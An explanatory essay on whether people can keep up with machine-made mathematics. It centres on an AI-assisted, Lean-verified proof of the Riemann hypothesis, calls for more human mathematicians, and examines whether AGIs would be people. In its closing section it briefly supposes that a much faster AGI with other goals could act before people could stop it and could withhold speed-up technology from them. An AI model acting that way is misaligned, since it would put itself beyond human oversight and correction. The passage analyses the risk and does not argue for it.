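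Someone who sees this can extend it to cubes. Adding a layer to three faces of a cube makes the next larger cube. Starting from one block, the first three layers contain 7, 19 and 37 blocks, so 1 + 7 = 8, 1 + 7 + 19 = 27 and 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 = 64 are all cubes. Being able to apply an idea to a new case is good evidence of understanding it.

Some proofs may have no simpler idea behind them. In 2016 Heule, Kullmann and Marek used a computer to prove that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red and blue so that no three with a² + b² = c² all share a colour, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 can't. The proof took up 200 terabytes, mostly because it had to eliminate a huge number of cases, and nobody knows a simpler reason why the colouring fails at 7,825. If there isn't one, a larger mind could look at more cases together but would have nothing further to understand. An example of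 cognitive closure would need an explanation that a machine grasps and people can't, not just a proof too long for people to read.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof that Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 looks like a candidate. The Riemann hypothesis concerns how closely prime numbers follow a smooth pattern. There are 455,052,511 primes below 10 billion, and the standard estimate is about 3,100 too high. If the hypothesis is true, then for every x above 2,657 the estimate is off by less than

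√x × ln x ÷ (8π)

which is about 92,000 when x is 10 billion. Computers can confirm this for particular values of x, but covering all of them takes a proof.

Alpöge worked with an internal version of Claude. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Among other things, Claude suggested how long to make a chain of constructions called theta lifts, according to International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). Even Alpöge did not fully understand the argument at first. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying he published it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

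Nobody needed to understand the proof to check it, because a small program within Lean, called the kernel, checked it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another. Agreement between the versions is strong evidence that a proof is correct, for the same reason that agreement between independent people is.

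A computer could also verify a flawless proof of the wrong statement. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had carefully checked the formal statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, several checkers accepted the proof, and the communities certified it the day after the announcement.

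Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes checking the 175,187 files himself. The result depends on 1,484,729 definitions and theorems, and an independent checker found no errors in them. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that the same checker took less than 28 minutes on his copy. A person reading one line a minute for eight hours a day would need about 97 years to read the 17 million lines.

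Most of those lines turned out to be unnecessary, and Alpöge acknowledged that the code contained a lot of needless material. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later said he was joking when he wrote that the proof came to more than 250,000 pages. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published two much shorter versions, and Rubinstein finished checking the shorter one the next day.

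| Version | Length | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Original Lean code | About 17 million lines | Alpöge and Claude |
| Readable Lean edition | About 300,000 lines | Sernau, colleagues and Claude |
| Compact Lean edition | About 76,000 lines | Sernau, colleagues and Claude |
| Working guide in ordinary mathematics | 265 pages, incomplete | Rubinstein, with Claude, Codex and Gemini |

Reading the compact edition at one line a minute would take about 158 days, so the original length was a poor guide to how hard the proof is to understand. But compact code can be hard to follow, and Sernau's team made the readable edition four times as long as the compact one.

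### How far people understand the proof

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) groups the 175,187 files into 14 components and then into three ideas. All three concern the zeta function, whose zeros (the places where it equals 0) determine the errors in the estimate of how many primes there are up to a given number. In its original form, the hypothesis is that all the zeros lie on one vertical line, apart from some well-known exceptions.

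1. Number theory provides an upper limit on certain sums over the primes.
2. A zero to the right of the line would push those sums above the limit, so there are no zeros there.
3. The zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line, so there are none to the left either.

Mathematicians understand the last two ideas well, but the hard part is establishing the upper limit. Rubinstein's guide reduces this step to 13 hypotheses in the language of ordinary number theory, all of which still need a written proof. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one of the central ideas, which is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. The basic conflict is familiar from whole numbers, where a number that is divisible by 1,024 and lies between −1,024 and 1,024 must be 0.

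By early December there were also two expositions of more than 1,000 pages each. AI did much of the work on them, and no one had yet reviewed them in full. International Business Times reported that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" by the proof but noted that nobody fully understood it. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* said that winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, were starting to understand it.

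Before the proof appeared, the mathematics broadcaster Grant Sanderson told Patel that it might connect existing fields, which suits a system with expert knowledge of all of them, or it might require a new body of theory, as Fermat's Last Theorem did. So far it seems to do the first. It links the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions, which mathematicians have studied since the nineteenth century, and Rubinstein's guide includes a census of the published results that the Lean code uses.

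This makes it a poor example of cognitive closure. People already have most of the concepts but don't grasp how so many of them fit together. They probably will, since they understood the outline within two weeks and have AI systems to help with the rest.

However, machines may be ahead for now. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of functions, with a formal proof that assumes three outside results as axioms. If its AI systems did most of the work, and if extending an idea is a sign of understanding it, they may have understood the method before people did.

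### When proofs arrive faster than understanding

However long people go without understanding something, that doesn't prove they never will. But they could fall further behind even if they were capable of understanding each result. Suppose AI systems produce ten major discoveries a month and mathematicians have time to understand one. After ten years, the systems will have made 1,200 discoveries, and mathematicians will understand 120 of them.

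Terence Tao warned of something like this in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Duke Kunshan University's *AI × LEARNING* (2026) reports his prediction that mathematics will move from an era of "proof scarcity" to one of "proof abundance". Tao sees solving and verifying a problem as only the first stages, because mathematicians still have to communicate the solution, digest it and make it part of their shared knowledge. According to OKdiario's *Los matemáticos avisan*, he also said that mathematicians were very close to having an important result that computers had verified and no human could explain. He told Prospect, in *Meet the ‘Mozart of maths’*, that AI can answer questions without any understanding of where the answers come from.

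The fullest argument for keeping up is *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (Sahai, 2026), a guest post by the computer scientist Amit Sahai that appeared on Tao's blog in September. Sahai imagines that an AI designs a fusion power plant with an output of one terawatt, more than a quarter of the world's current average electricity use. The plant relies on principles that no human had thought of. Robots are ready to build it, and the AI may even have proved that it is safe.

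Sahai's main point is that a theorem holds only within a model. The proof might show that the walls will survive any shutdown if the metal behaves as the equations describe. To decide whether to trust it, people need to understand the model, the experiments that support it and how uncertain those are. Sahai doesn't ask them to repeat work that a machine does more reliably, and he accepts that involving humans doesn't automatically improve a decision.

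AI systems could judge the model as well. Sahai calls this a serious position, but objects that decisions of enormous consequence would then rest on reasons that no human community understands. He proposes a large reserve of mathematically trained people whom society could call on. Groups of them might spend a term or a year studying a single set of ideas with help from AI systems.

His proposal depends on people being able to understand such ideas by working on them together. If McGinn is right that there are theories no human can understand, more mathematicians won't help with those. People could still build small plants and see whether they worked, but they wouldn't know why, and the results might not apply to a plant a million times more powerful.

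In one of Sahai's groups, 50 people might each understand one part of a design without any of them understanding why the whole design works. The grouping that helps with long proofs can help here too. Each expert could give the others a short summary to reason with, as long as someone can see how the summaries fit together.

### Would AGIs be people?

Deutsch draws a moral conclusion from shared reach. He told Patel that an AGI would be capable of the same kinds of thought as people, which includes science and art and also falling in love and being good or evil. He therefore holds that AGIs would be people, and that they would not stand to us as we stand to insects. The argument can be set out like this:

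1. An AGI creates explanations.
2. Anything that creates explanations can understand whatever any other explainer can, given enough memory and time.
3. Therefore people and AGIs can understand the same things.
4. Therefore AGIs are people and will not be to us as we are to insects.

The last step doesn't follow from the others alone. If "person" just means something that creates explanations, AGIs are people by definition, but nothing follows about how anyone should treat them. In the moral sense, a person is someone others can wrong, which usually has to do with what they can feel and what can go well or badly for them.

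A machine that creates knowledge by the same rules as people doesn't necessarily have feelings. A person and a machine could both accept a proof because its steps are valid, although only the person enjoyed it. Deutsch finds it implausible that creativity could reach the human level without consciousness. He may be right, but this is a further premise about creativity, and it doesn't follow from people and machines being able to understand the same things. The premise is most convincing for an emulation of a human brain, which would reproduce whatever processes make people conscious if consciousness depends on the program. An AGI of another design might create explanations by quite different processes.

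We would also need a separate argument to show that an AGI has interests. An AGI has to choose what to work on, so it must have preferences of some kind. But a program can prefer one chess move to another without being any worse off if it loses the game. To have interests, an AGI would need to have something at stake, such as its own survival or happiness, and being able to explain physics doesn't give it that.

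Two minds that can understand the same things may still have different goals. Two generals can understand the same maps and the same theory of war and still want opposite outcomes. Deutsch thinks people can criticise and improve moral ideas just as they do scientific ones, so an AGI could come to see that its goals were wrong. That gives people a reason to argue with it, which they don't have with an insect. But the AGI would also have to care about the argument's conclusion, and many intelligent people have stolen despite understanding why they shouldn't.

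The comparison with insects involves a difference in both understanding and power. Even if people could understand everything an AGI could, the difference in power would remain. An AGI that thought a million times faster than a person would do more than a century of thinking in an hour. People might eventually understand everything it had done, but too late to stop it. Deutsch answers that people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. That would protect them only if they got the technology in time, and an AGI with other goals might have a reason to keep it from them.
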